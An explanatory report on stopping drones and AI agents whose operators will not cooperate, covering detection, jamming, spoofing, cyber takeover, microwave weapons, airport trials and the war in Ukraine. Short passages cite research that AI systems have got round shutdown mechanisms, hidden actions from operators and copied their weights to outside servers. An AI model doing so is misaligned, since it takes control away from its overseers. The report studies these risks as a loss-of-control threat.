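# Stopping Drones and AI Agents Without the Operator's Cooperation

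## What it takes to stop a machine from outside

Police, armies, airports and computer-security teams have to deal with machines whose operators refuse to switch them off, cannot be reached, or do not know what their machine is doing. These are uncooperative operators. External interruption means stopping their machines by action from outside, without the operator's stop command. Most of the practical experience with it comes from drones. AI agents, which are AI models that people set up to take actions on computers over many steps towards a goal, raise the same problem, but people have far less practice at stopping them.

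On the night of 10 to 11 November 2026, a drone flew from Belarus into Lithuania, crossed briefly into Poland and then turned north over Lithuania again. NATO fighter pilots saw it near the city of Kaunas but did not fire because wreckage would have fallen on a built-up area, Rear Admiral Giedrius Premeneckas of the Lithuanian armed forces told reporters in *Kariuomenė* (2026). Conditions then got somewhat worse. The jets needed several passes and tried twice to destroy the drone further north, but failed both times. It flew on into Latvia, and the Lithuanian military had no information about it after that.

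One missile missed and destroyed itself, and its remains fell in the Biržai district. Anti-terrorist police, forensic experts and soldiers went to a village there, according to the news site Daily Baltic (*Missile fired at drone falls in Biržai district*, 2026). The people in charge therefore had to choose between leaving a drone that might have been harmless in the air and creating debris that would certainly be dangerous, without knowing the drone's type or who had launched it. Collateral harm is the harm that stopping a machine does to people and systems other than the target. Waiting for open country reduced that harm, but it also meant giving up what seems to have been the better shot.

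### Who is not cooperating

A hostile operator knows what the machine is doing and wants it to continue, so persuasion is unlikely to work. *Counter-Drone Systems* (2019), Holland Michel's overview from a research centre at Bard College, describes an attack in Caracas in August 2018. Two commercial drones carrying explosives descended on a military parade in an apparent attempt to assassinate Venezuela's president.

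Other operators are absent or unaware. Holland Michel notes that at the 2019 Super Bowl, a federal team with equipment for disabling drones found that it could usually just locate the pilot and ask for the flight to end. An operator who has already lost control of a drone may be willing to call it back but unable to. Ukrainian drones have crashed in all three Baltic states, and local officials blame Russian electronic warfare, the military use of radio signals to disrupt an enemy's equipment, for pushing them off course. A Romanian jet shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia on 19 May 2026, and French jets shot down a stray drone over Latvia on 8 June, as AFP reported in *French NATO jets shoot down stray drone in Latvia* (2026).

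Sometimes a machine's own behaviour makes it hard to stop. In drones, this is still mostly a by-product of safety engineering. Holland Michel mentions a research drone that dodges fast-moving objects to avoid hitting birds, and the same behaviour could also make it dodge a net. For AI, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, conclude from recent experiments and incidents that AI systems can get round shutdown mechanisms to continue a task. The extreme case is loss of control, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues consider this hypothetical but see early signs of it.

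The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Police can arrest or deter a hostile pilot and phone an unaware one, but neither step helps if the machine's own behaviour keeps it going. The categories also overlap, since an agent could both have a careless owner and bypass its off switch.

### Five steps, and what goes wrong at each

Any external interruption runs through the same sequence: detect the machine, identify it, decide what to do, act, and confirm that the action worked.

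Detection equipment can miss drones and raise false alarms. Radar can miss a small drone flying close to the ground. Microphones and radio receivers compare what they pick up with a library of known models, so they may miss a new one. More sensitive equipment catches more drones but also raises more false alarms. Holland Michel reports that in tests by the US aviation regulator, staff spent a great deal of time telling the two apart in cluttered surroundings. On the night of the Lithuanian intrusion, the region's sensors registered four drones and dozens of suspected weather balloons, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026).

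Camera-based detectors have particular trouble with birds. *Securing the Skies* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of drone-detection research, lists one program that scored 0.97 out of 1 on one set of drone videos and about 0.50 on another set designed to test whether software can tell drones from birds. A laboratory score is therefore weak evidence of how well a program will work at a particular airfield.

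Doubt about whether drones were present can last for months, as it did at Copenhagen Airport. The airport suspended flights on 22 September 2025 after sightings of flying objects, and Denmark's prime minister called the incident the most serious hybrid attack yet on the country's critical infrastructure. Nine months later the police closed their investigation without a suspect. They could neither confirm nor rule out drone activity, as Jeppesen and Rasmussen reported in *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown* (2026). A week before the police closed the case, the Danish armed forces had concluded that drones did fly over military sites in September 2025.

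AI agents may have no single moment of arrival to detect. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, and their list of documented behaviours includes AI systems that concealed their actions from their operators.

Identification means working out what an object is, whose it is and why it is there. It is harder than detection. In one line of research covered in the survey by Dong and colleagues, an early program used a public collection of radio recordings to detect whether a drone was present with 99.7% accuracy, but sorted the signals into ten finer classes with only 46.8% accuracy. By 2023, another program had reached 99.5% on the ten classes. However, the collection covers only three types of drone, and a defender may well face a different type.

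None of this reveals intent. At the same Super Bowl, an FBI team was "seconds away" from stopping a drone that turned out to be filming the event with permission, an official told Holland Michel. In September 2025, Danish soldiers fired at what they took for drones over the Borris training area while a Norwegian passenger plane was passing overhead. The military admitted the overlap only in October 2026, after first giving a wrong timeline for the 43 shots, as the newspaper B.T. reported in *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (2026). The soldiers insist that they never fired at an aeroplane, and after a year of inquiry the military still judges only that the targets were probably drones, according to a second B.T. article, *Forsvaret erkender fejl men afviser skud mod fly* (2026).

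Defenders often have to decide quickly. Holland Michel gives the example of a team guarding a crowd with sensors that can identify a drone at 750 metres. A drone approaching at 15 metres per second, an ordinary speed for a commercial model in 2019, gives the team 50 seconds to choose a response. The team may also lack the legal power to respond, since only four US federal departments had authority to bring down drones at the time. And the right decision may be to do nothing. Copenhagen police chose not to shoot in September 2025 because the airport was full of passengers and close to fuel depots and housing, The National (2025) reported. An inspector spoke then of the danger of taking down "such big drones". The decision not to shoot looks even better given what the police could establish by the following June.

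An attempt to stop a machine can miss, as it did over Lithuania. In July 2016, according to Holland Michel, a simple fixed-wing drone that entered Israeli airspace from Syria survived two Patriot missiles and an attack by a fighter jet. An attempt can also reach the machine and have no effect, because it removes something the machine was not using. Or it can work but bring the drone down on someone. Much depends on the failsafe, the manufacturer's or owner's programming for whether the drone hovers, lands or flies home when it loses a signal. A defender who cuts the signal triggers that response, and may not know what it will be.

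Confirmation gets the least attention of the five. On 27 November 2026 Latvia launched an interceptor drone at an intruder near its eastern border. The interceptor returned to its launch site, but it was still unclear where the intruder had come from or whether it had been destroyed, as Cole reported in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (2026). Lithuania's military could not identify the type of intruder it faced because it had no wreckage to examine. When there is wreckage, somebody has to collect it, and a fallen drone may carry explosives, a battery that can catch fire or rotors that still turn.

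### What the machines depend on

A dependency is something that a machine needs in order to keep working. External interruption nearly always means taking one away. A drone has only a few:

- The command link is the radio connection that carries the pilot's instructions. Jamming drowns out a signal that the machine needs, and it does nothing to a drone that flies without an active link.
- Navigation usually means satellite positioning such as GPS. Defenders can jam it too, or use spoofing, which feeds the machine a false signal that it takes for a true one.
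- The onboard computer keeps the aircraft stable and carries out the flight plan. In a cyber takeover the defender gains control through the drone's own software or command link.
- Power and airframe are the battery or fuel, the motors and the body. Physical defeat damages or catches the drone with a projectile, a net, an interceptor drone, a laser or a microwave pulse (the pulse works by disabling the electronics).

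An AI agent has no airframe, and the things it needs may belong to several different companies:

- Model weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training has adjusted and that determine how the model responds to anything put to it. They sit in files. Anyone who has the files and suitable computers can run the model.
- Computing power comes from specialised chips, usually in a data centre, a building full of computers with its own cooling and heavy-duty power supply. Few users own one. Most rent from a cloud provider, a company that sells time on its machines over the internet. Distributed compute is computing power spread over many machines, often with several owners and in several countries.
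- A network connection lets the agent reach websites, other computers and the people it works for.
- Credentials are the passwords, keys and accounts that let it into other systems, and often the payment account that rents its computers.
- Electricity keeps all of this running.

Many agents are small programs that send requests to a model on the developer's machines and carry out the answers. The developer can stop such an agent by closing the account it uses, much as a pilot can call a drone home by radio. If the operator has a private copy of the model's weights, no supplier can do that, and stopping the agent falls to whoever controls the computers, the network or the power. These also serve other people, so shutting down a data centre to stop one agent would stop every other customer's work there.

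### One body and many copies

A drone is a single physical object in one place. It can be hard to find and harder to hit, but once it is wrecked, it is permanently out of action, and the wreckage proves it. Drones can also come in groups, and Holland Michel points out that ten of them will defeat a net launcher that holds five nets. But the ten can still be counted, and each replacement costs money and has to be obtained.

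An AI agent can run as many copies at once, since the same weights file works on any suitable computer. The copies can be in different places and have different owners. Stopping ninety-nine of a hundred copies leaves one running, and even after all hundred are stopped, somebody can restart the agent from the file. A stored copy needs no electricity and gives off no signal. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list copying weights to outside servers among the abilities AI systems have demonstrated. Their evidence comes from controlled experiments as well as real use, so it does not establish that any copy has survived on its own.

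In some ways, an AI agent is easier to stop than a drone. Large models need a great deal of computing power to run, and data centres, unlike the drone over Kaunas, are big, fixed buildings with known owners. Running a model at full strength is therefore expensive and hard to hide, although storing a copy is not.

Because an agent can have copies, "stopping" it can mean three things, which hardly differ for a wrecked drone. Interruption makes the machine stop what it is doing, perhaps only for a while. For example, a cloud provider may switch off the rented computer an agent runs on, and the customer may start the agent again elsewhere that evening. Containment keeps a system from spreading or acting further, though the system may still exist. This can happen to a botnet, a network of other people's computers infected with software that obeys a remote controller. In a takedown, an operation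 by police, courts or companies to disable a botnet or an illegal online service, the police may seize the controller's servers. The infected computers then receive no more orders, but the software remains on them.

Eradication removes every working copy of a system and every means by which it could return. Suppose a small firm finds an unwanted agent on two office computers. Its technicians delete the program and the weights from both, wipe the backups and cancel the logins the agent had used. They have eradicated the agent unless it had also reached a third computer that nobody checked, which they could not discover by examining the first two.

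## Engineering studies and trials of counter-drone methods

Jamming, spoofing, cyber takeover and physical defeat each deprive a drone of something different, and each fails if the drone can do without it. Most equipment on sale in 2019 relied on jamming. Holland Michel counted 362 products that could act on a drone rather than only detect one. Of these, 259 jammed signals, 31 used spoofing (which included cyber takeover), 27 used nets, 18 used lasers and eight were drones built to ram other drones. Some products combined several methods. The count is seven years old, but the methods are much the same today.

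### Jamming

A drone's receiver can pick out the pilot's instructions only if their signal is clearly stronger than the other radio energy around it. A jammer adds radio energy until the receiver can no longer do this. Both the pilot's signal and the jammer's weaken as they travel, so jamming depends heavily on how far each transmitter is from the drone. According to Holland Michel, many jammers in 2019 reached only a few hundred metres and needed a clear line of sight to the drone.

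A drone that loses its control link to jamming follows its failsafe, which usually makes it land or fly home. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to the autopilot's settings. Manufacturers designed these failsafes for honest pilots who fly out of range, not to help police stop drones. The person with the jammer therefore decides when the drone stops obeying its pilot, but not where it goes. That is fine over an empty field, but over a crowd, a drone that comes straight down may be more dangerous than one that flies on.

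Jamming can also target satellite navigation signals, which are easy to drown out because they travel more than 20,000 kilometres and reach the drone weaker than the receiver's own electronic noise (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation*). The drone's position estimate becomes erratic or disappears. The drone may then drift, lose its heading or crash, though Holland Michel describes the usual response as hovering, landing or flying home.

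A jammed drone may start to fly home without being able to navigate there. Most small drones find their way back by satellite positioning alone, according to Sharifi and colleagues, and many jammers block the satellite signals along with the command link.

These methods work only if the drone is using the signal. A drone needs no radio command link if it follows a stored route or receives its commands through a fibre-optic cable, as some drones in the war in Ukraine do. A drone that keeps its radio link can still be made harder to jam. *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) groups the ways of doing this into six broad strategies: sending a stronger signal, moving away from the interference, filtering it out, hiding the signal, misleading the jammer, and passing messages by another path.

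Most of these defenses against jamming add weight, drain the battery or need computing power, and small drones can spare little of any of these. Sharifi and colleagues consider antenna arrays too bulky for small drones, though the arrays can cancel out a jammer's signal. Techniques that spread a signal over many channels are light and already common. Consumer drones had them by 2019 because they gave pilots a more reliable connection, so a drone may resist jamming even though nobody designed it to.

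Flying a drone without satellite navigation is harder than flying it without a pilot. Cameras and motion sensors can guide a drone for a while, but their errors build up. Zeng and colleagues conclude that only satellite navigation gives a precise absolute position over long periods. Research on drones that navigate without satellites was well under way by 2019, and Holland Michel's list of such work includes Russian and American military programmes.

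A jammer affects every receiver within range that uses the same part of the radio spectrum. At an airport it could interrupt air traffic management, and elsewhere it could block emergency radio. If a pilot controls the drone over the mobile phone network, jamming the drone also jams nearby phones. A stronger jammer reaches further but also disturbs more people. Narrow beams reduce this problem, but as of 2019 nobody had certified them as entirely safe.

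### Spoofing

Spoofing usually acts on satellite navigation too, but it replaces the signal instead of removing it. Civil satellite signals are open and unencrypted, so a receiver has difficulty telling a real signal from a false one in the same format. According to Zeng and colleagues, jamming makes position readings scatter at random, while spoofing shifts them all in a consistent direction.

The drone's failsafe may never start, since the autopilot registers no loss of signal. The drone keeps correcting its course towards its intended position, using a false reading of its current one. A skilled defender may be able to lead it away from a protected site, but a less skilled one may send it somewhere more dangerous. Yang and colleagues list severe deviations from the planned path, entry into restricted areas and complete loss of control among the possible results.

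The best-known early demonstration took place in June 2012, when Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas at Austin sent false GPS signals to a small helicopter drone at White Sands in New Mexico. The drone dropped towards the ground until a safety pilot took over. The test showed that the method could work, but it did not show how often it would work on a stranger's drone, because it involved only one aircraft, on a test range, with everyone cooperating.

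Spoofing has stricter requirements than jamming, because the drone must be navigating by satellite and its receiver must accept the false signal. Holland Michel calls spoofing systems technically very difficult to build and doubts that they work on all drones. In principle, a designer can defeat them by having the drone check its satellite position against its other sensors and reject a reading that does not fit. Sharifi and colleagues still list this kind of check as an open research problem for low-cost autopilots, so cheap drones probably remain vulnerable to spoofing.

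Other users of satellite navigation may also pick up the false signal. This is arguably worse for them than jamming, because a pilot may not notice that a displayed position is false but will know something is wrong if the display goes blank.

### Cyber takeover

In a cyber takeover, the drone typically treats the defender's commands as its pilot's. This gives the cleanest result of any available method, because the drone lands intact where the defender wants, with its stored data preserved for investigators. Takeover also needs far less radio energy than jamming the whole link, so people nearby should notice little.

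This method requires a weakness in the particular drone being targeted. Sharifi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Rodday and colleagues inserted control commands into a drone's wireless connection, which used an outdated and easily broken form of encryption. Many consumer drones use their makers' own methods for pairing a controller with an aircraft, so a weakness in one model may not exist in another. The drone must also be receiving radio signals. Better encryption removes the weakness, and a manufacturer can sometimes fix it with a software update, without knowing that a police force depended on it.

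The remaining harm falls mainly on other drone users. Taking over a drone that had permission to fly, like the one filming the 2019 Super Bowl, would still be a mistake, though a less harmful one than shooting it down. Holland Michel notes that in the United States, taking control of somebody's drone could also break computer fraud law, and intercepting its signals could break wiretapping law.

Stopping drones would be simpler if the authorities had authorized access to them. Manufacturers often load permanent no-fly areas, such as those around airports, into the drones they sell. But the police also announce temporary restrictions for large events or politicians' visits, and Rout and Kumar (2025), in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, find few means of enforcing these on a drone that does not comply. They propose research into giving a regulator a role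 in the drone network itself. Such a system would help with careless owners but not with home-built drones, and it would create a control channel that attackers could try to use.

### Physical defeat

Of the counter-drone methods, physical defeat depends least on how the drone is flying, because every drone has a body to target, but it depends heavily on aim.

A projectile has to hit a small, moving drone, a net has to reach it and tangle its rotors, and an interceptor drone has to catch up with it. All three struggle with drones that fly fast or change direction unpredictably. A laser needs a clear view of the drone to burn through a vital part of its airframe. Unlike the other methods, a microwave pulse can affect several drones at once if they are all within the beam.

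A stopped drone nearly always falls. Some nets come with a parachute, but Holland Michel points out that it may not open properly, or may not have time to open if the drone is low. A projectile that misses is also dangerous because it too comes down. Lasers and microwaves reach well beyond the drone and could endanger an aircraft above it. Some methods may also destroy parts that investigators want to examine.

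Drones have also proved harder to damage than they look. In 2017 a US military organisation that works on improvised threats invited established defence firms and startups to a five-day exercise to test their products against drones roughly 200 metres away. The organisers found the drones "very resilient against damage" and concluded that most of the products needed more work. Holland Michel adds that exercises up to 2019 suggested the problem persisted.

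A designer can make a drone's airframe harder to hit or cheaper to lose, but cannot remove it. Speed and agility help. Flying in large groups also helps, because a group can use up a weapon's shots or spread over more sky than a beam covers. This is the main reason armies have become interested in microwave weapons, which do not run out of ammunition in the usual sense.

The table below sets the methods side by side.

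| Method | What it acts on | What the drone does next | What must be true | What weakens it | Who else is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming the command link | Radio link to the pilot | Lands, hovers or flies home | The drone is using a radio link and is within reach | A stored route, a cable or a sturdier link | Radio and phone users nearby |
| Jamming satellite navigation | Satellite positioning | Hovers, lands, drifts or tries to fly home | The drone has no good substitute | Navigation by camera and motion sensors | Aircraft, and systems that rely on satellite time |
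| Spoofing | Satellite positioning | Flies on, to the wrong place | The receiver accepts the false signal | Checks against other sensors | Anyone whose receiver picks up the false signal |
| Cyber takeover | Command link or onboard software | Follows the defender's commands | The defender knows a weakness and the drone is listening | Better encryption, updated software, no open link | Owners of drones taken by mistake |
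| Projectiles and nets | Airframe and rotors | Falls, or descends by parachute | The shot hits | Speed, agility, numbers | People below, or in the path of a miss |
| Interceptor drones | Airframe and rotors | Falls | The interceptor catches it | Speed, agility, numbers | People below both drones |
| Lasers | Airframe | Falls | Clear view of the drone | Speed, numbers | People below, and aircraft beyond the target |
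| Microwaves | Onboard electronics | Falls | The drone is inside the beam and close enough | A group wider than the beam | People below, and aircraft beyond the target |

### One hobby drone, flown in two ways

Suppose somebody is flying an ordinary hobby drone by hand near a stadium, using its camera feed. Nearly every method in the table could work, but the police may not need any of them, because the radio traffic between the drone and its controller can lead them to the pilot. If they jam the command link, the drone lands or returns to its launch point. If they have a takeover system that covers this model, they can land it themselves. Jamming or spoofing satellite navigation is less decisive, because if the drone drifts, the pilot can see this and may be able to correct it by hand. A net would work if the drone came close enough.

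Now the owner programs a route into the same drone, switches off the controller and leaves. The drone takes off and follows the route with no link to anyone.

There is now no radio traffic to trace, so radio detectors will not find the drone, and there is no operator nearby for the police to question. Jamming the command link has no effect, and cyber takeover no longer has its usual entry point. Methods that interfere with satellite navigation, however, are more effective than before, because the drone steers by satellite and no human is there to notice that it has gone off course. Jamming the satellite signal may make the drone hover or land, and spoofing it may lead the drone away. Physical defeat works as well as it did on the first flight.

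The drone is the same in both cases, but a police force that had tested its jammer on the first flight would have learned nothing useful about the second. If the owner replaced satellite navigation with a camera that recognises the ground, physical defeat would be the only method left, and it is the one that risks dropping debris on people.

### Trials at working airports

INTERPOL and the Norwegian police tested 17 counter-drone systems at Oslo's main airport from 28 to 30 September 2021. The airport stayed open, and more than 2,000 flights arrived or departed during the exercise. Most of the tests concerned detection, but on the last day seven suppliers tested nine jammers.

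In the procedure INTERPOL (2022) describes, each supplier chose the drone's starting distance and then jammed the drone for ten seconds. If the pilot still had control, they brought the drone 100 metres closer and the supplier jammed it again. The run ended when the pilot lost control and the drone began its automatic flight home.

Seven of the nine jammers (78%) worked, one never did, and the organisers disqualified another for jamming GPS. The distances are more informative than the success rate. The seven took effect at between 300 and 1,000 metres, and none worked at the distance where its supplier had chosen to start. One supplier asked to start at 1,500 metres with a handheld jammer that worked only when the drone was within 550. These results suggest that a buyer should not expect a jammer to work at the longest distance its supplier hopes for. They don't prove that suppliers overrated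 their products, because some may have started far out on purpose to find the limit.

The organisers had ruled out satellite jamming in advance because many systems at the airport take their time from GPS. The disqualified device may have been good at stopping drones, but the same problem would prevent the airport from using it during a real incident.

Defenders have to detect a drone before they can jam it. Seven systems tested at Oslo, each combining several kinds of sensor, took between 9 and 273 seconds to detect the drone, except on one flight when one system missed it entirely. The slower detections could leave a team guarding a crowd no time to respond.

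D-Fend Solutions (2021) announced that its takeover product, which was also at the exercise, took control of a single drone there and landed it safely. INTERPOL's list of countermeasure results contains only jammers, so the company's announcement is the sole evidence for this claim.

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), ran a much larger programme. Its staff made 14,772 flights with 42 drones at five airports, from Atlantic City to Seattle. They evaluated 21 technologies for detecting drones and nine for stopping them by interrupting or taking over the radio link. Three of the nine completed the programme, compared with 62% of the detection technologies, according to *Section 383 Update and UAS Detection System Process* (Lyons and Patterson, 2024).

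That result is the share of products that reached the end of the tests, not the share of drones stopped. Defense Daily's *FAA Drone Detection And Mitigation Testing Shows Mixed Results* reported that the FAA was still analysing how well those products had performed when the official in charge gave these percentages. The main reasons for dropping vendors were radio-frequency problems and poor performance. Seven more vendors had withdrawn before signing a contract, for reasons that included the war in Ukraine and supply chains. The one-in-three figure therefore covers only vendors confident enough to take part, and the wider market could well be worse.

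A product can also pass such a test and still cause trouble for lawful drones nearby. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Federal Efforts to Address Unauthorized Drone Flights Near Airports* (2024) that the FAA had acknowledged that such products could affect its plans for routine drone traffic but had not set out how it would assess the effects. GAO recommended that it do so, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

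In April 2026, the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration, which is responsible for security at US airports, spent a week testing various counter-drone systems against several types of drone, according to the FAA's *TSA Counter Drone Testing* (2026).

### Military demonstrations with microwaves and groups of drones

On 26 August 2025, the American company Epirus demonstrated its microwave weapon, Leonidas, at Camp Atterbury in Indiana to invited officials from across the US Department of Defense and nine allied countries. Epirus (2025) reports that the weapon disabled all 61 drones that flew, including 49 at once with a single pulse.

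Axios' *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (2025), from the only news outlet at the event, describes the same 49 quadcopters (drones with four rotors) dropping at once at the end of a two-hour show. There is no reason to doubt that this happened, but it is harder to say how much a result like this predicts.

By the company's own description, the 61 drones came down in about seven engagements: two groups of three from opposite directions, two single drones flying close together, one drone alone, three drones at different distances, and the 49. Counted as engagements rather than drones, the result is seven successes out of seven. A weapon that failed one time in three would still succeed seven times in a row about 6% of the time, since (2/3)⁷ is roughly 0.06. So even if the conditions had been realistic, the demonstration could not rule out a failure rate that would worry a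 base commander.

One of the smaller engagements may matter more for bystanders than the large one. Two drones flew close together, an audience member picked one, and Leonidas disabled it without affecting the other. In another engagement, the operators dropped a drone inside a safe area marked out beforehand. If Leonidas can do both reliably, that would remove two of the usual objections to microwave weapons. But each happened only once, and the operators controlled what was in the sky.

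In April 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence announced that soldiers in west Wales had used a radio-wave weapon on more than 100 drones in a series of trials. They brought down two swarms in one engagement, according to Rozouvan's *UK radio frequency directed energy weapon downs first UAV swarm in test*. Each swarm had eight drones, according to The Next Web's *UK unleashes drone-zapping microwave weapon amid defence tech drive* (2025). The weapon was then effective up to about half a mile, and CBS News reported the government's claim that it works on threats that electronic warfare cannot jam.

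A year later, Thales UK tested its version in Gloucestershire with the component maker Teledyne e2v. They downed 80 quadcopters weighing a kilogram each, but one at a time. A Thales representative confirmed that the company had not tested it on a swarm (Barton, 2026, *Thales tests RapidDestroyer radio frequency weapon against quadcopters*). Eighty separate engagements are much better evidence that a weapon works repeatedly than 49 drones downed in one pulse, but the single pulse is better evidence that it can cope with many at once. We can't calculate a success rate from either total without knowing the number of attempts.

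Microwaves act directly on a drone's electronics, so they should also work on drones that have no radio link to jam. Epirus (2026) released a video of Leonidas disabling a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable at a US government test site in December 2025. The company described it as the first known case. The result is important if it holds up, but this is again a manufacturer's account of its own demonstration.

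The US Army has begun to try such weapons as part of larger exercises. An experiment in March 2026 included a truck-mounted microwave weapon paired with a radar that found its targets, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army tests mobile microwave drone killer system*. Testing the sensor and the weapon together is closer to real use than firing at drones in known positions.

### Why trials flatter the methods

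The Oslo jammers were all tested on the same new, unmodified consumer drone, a DJI Mini 2. INTERPOL reports that radio-signal detectors did best on the most popular brands, because their libraries contained those brands, and warns that modified or home-built drones might have produced different results. The same must be true of takeover systems, which also depend on knowing the model.

*Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* (2025), a paper by a European research team, draws on a review of more than 200 drone incidents in Europe. The team attributes 55% of them to people who often break the rules without necessarily meaning harm, 25% to criminals and 10% to terrorists. Most incidents involved off-the-shelf drones. A trial with ordinary drones is therefore a reasonable guide for a police force that mainly deals with reckless hobbyists, but a poor one for an airport worried about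 a hostile state. The team also notes that modified and custom-built drones are becoming more common.

INTERPOL found that most testing takes place in very open areas away from the intended site, and that performance there often fails to carry over. In a city, buildings block the line of sight and there are many other radio signals. The Oslo trial was more realistic than most because it took place at a working airport. Even there, the organisers planned many scenarios but flew only a limited number of flight paths, partly to give each system a reasonable chance of detecting the drone. The suppliers' trained staff also operated the equipment, whereas in routine use the operator would be a police officer or security guard, who might be tired.

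Some of these results come from companies with a financial interest in them. Epirus organised the Camp Atterbury event, chose the flight scenarios and published the results. The event was a sales demonstration, which the company's announcement describes as "optimized for in-person viewing". Thales and D-Fend Solutions were also reporting on products they sell, and companies have no obligation to publish their failures. None of the manufacturers Holland Michel approached in 2019 would give details of how their products performed in real use, and US security officials said privately that many did not perform as advertised.

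Some trial conditions also biased results against the systems tested. Epirus used hardware it had designed in 2022 and had to stay within the site's range limits. It expects its newer version to reach more than twice as far. At Oslo, the ban on satellite jamming ruled out a method that some suppliers might have used effectively. I think these effects are smaller than the ones above, but they are a reason not to apply a standard discount to every published figure.

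A related weakness of academic results is that nobody can compare them. Sharifi and colleagues find that studies of resistance to jamming use different jammers, different assumptions about the radio environment and different measures of success. Dong and colleagues report the same problem in research on drone detection, and add that public test data rarely cover jamming or large groups. One dataset built for studying swarms contains at most 23 drones, fewer than half the number that flew together at Camp Atterbury.

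### Attempts at a standard test

Researchers have been trying to standardize counter-drone testing for about a decade. Work for the US Department of Energy produced a test method in 2017, but it never became a standard. The need grew around 2020, when there were so many products on the market that buyers could no longer tell them apart. Police forces and other agencies ran their own trials, but these were expensive, and the agencies learned little from them about how the products would perform at other sites.

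*Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* describes the method of COURAGEOUS, an EU-funded project and the most developed public attempt to standardize such testing. The team had to reconcile the controlled, repeatable tests that a fair comparison needs with tests in uncontrolled conditions, which are also needed because the systems must work day and night in all weathers.

Their solution uses ten standard scenarios, covering situations such as public events, borders and important buildings. Each test drone carries a recorder that logs its true path, and the product under test has to report what it detected in a common data format. The testers compare the two to measure, among other things, how far off the reported position was and how long the product took to detect the drone. They convert the measurements into scores, which each buyer can weight to suit its own needs. The team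 tested the method at Athens airport, a Belgian military base and a Spanish test centre, using commercial and home-built drones. Police pilots also flew some missions without telling the companies what to expect, which addresses at least one weakness of scripted demonstrations.

However, the method covers only detection, tracking and identification, so it does not measure how well a system stops drones. The team calls this limit "highly artificial" and wants future work to include what happens after identification. Extending the method will not be straightforward. A detection score can be based on comparing two recorded paths, but a score for stopping drones would also have to cover where the drone came down, what else the countermeasure disturbed and whether it still worked on a drone flying without a link. Some of those tests would destroy the drone each time.

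European and American aviation groups are also writing counter-drone standards for airports. The German standards institute has a standard for drone detection, and Britain's protective security authority is preparing a test standard. The International Organization for Standardization is drafting guidance for users and manufacturers. NATO holds a yearly exercise to test whether different countries' systems can work together.

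Better tests will not necessarily improve public knowledge of how well counter-drone equipment works. The COURAGEOUS team published its method in full but withheld the results, because performance data on equipment that protects important sites are sensitive. That is reasonable, since a list of what each product misses would help an attacker, but it means that public performance figures will continue to come largely from the companies that sell the equipment.

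## War records: what happened when drones stopped needing a radio link

Since February 2022, Russia and Ukraine have each been trying to stop drones that the other side keeps redesigning, and no trial reproduces those conditions. Thousands of drones a month fly in each direction, making the war the largest source of observations on stopping machines without their operators' cooperation. But nearly all the numbers come from the two armies or from analysts who depend on the armies for information.

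### Jamming of small drones, 2022 and 2023

Jamming worked very well at first. The military analyst Jack Watling, citing operational data, wrote in The Spectator that Ukrainian forces lost 90% of the drones they flew before July 2022, mainly to electronic warfare. Quadcopters lasted three flights on average, and fixed-wing drones lasted six.

The 90% loss figure covers the whole life of each drone, so it is not a jammer's success rate. If a quadcopter lasts three flights on average, roughly one flight in three ends in a loss. For the fixed-wing drones, it is roughly one in six. But losses understate what jamming achieved. Watling points out that a drone could survive a flight and still fail to find its target because interference had disrupted its link, navigation or sensors. Watling thinks Ukraine's drones stayed useful mainly because there were so many of them.

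By May 2023 the usual estimate of Ukrainian losses was about 10,000 drones a month. It came from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, as reported in Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses "at 10,000 a month"*. RUSI also found roughly one major Russian electronic warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front, with crews who made little effort to avoid interfering with other equipment. According to UAS Vision, the loss figure came from three unnamed Ukrainian officers, and RUSI did not break it down by model. The figure covers losses from every cause, so it is not a measure of jamming, although people often quote it as one.

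Counting losses then became less useful because the typical drone changed. A first-person-view (FPV) attack drone, which a pilot steers into a target through its camera, is destroyed whether it succeeds or fails, so the useful figure is the share that reach their targets. Ukraine's use of drones rose from about 10,000 a month in 2024 to more than 200,000 a month in 2025, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based partly on 38 interviews with soldiers, manufacturers and officials. A Russian counter-drone unit told the newspaper Izvestia that 90% of Ukrainian FPV drones in its area failed to reach their targets, as reported in EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones 'Fall Prey' To Russian EW Attacks*. The unit was describing its own work in one sector, and the same account attributes some of the failures to distance and terrain.

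### Fibre-optic cable and onboard guidance

On 7 March 2024 the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov documented Russian FPV drones that trailed a thin fibre-optic cable back to the pilot instead of using a radio link. Ukrainian forces copied the idea within a week, according to Molloy.

A Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that the company had built a cable-guided drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000, and that large-scale production of the fibre came only in 2024 and 2025. Price apparently held the method back, since radio-controlled drones were cheaper and there was little reason to pay more until jamming became dense. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, reported that by September 2025 Russian forces were attaching cables to the Molniya, a cheaply made fixed-wing drone. In January 2026 cable-guided drones on both sides typically reached 15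 to 25 kilometres, and some reports since then give two or three times that.

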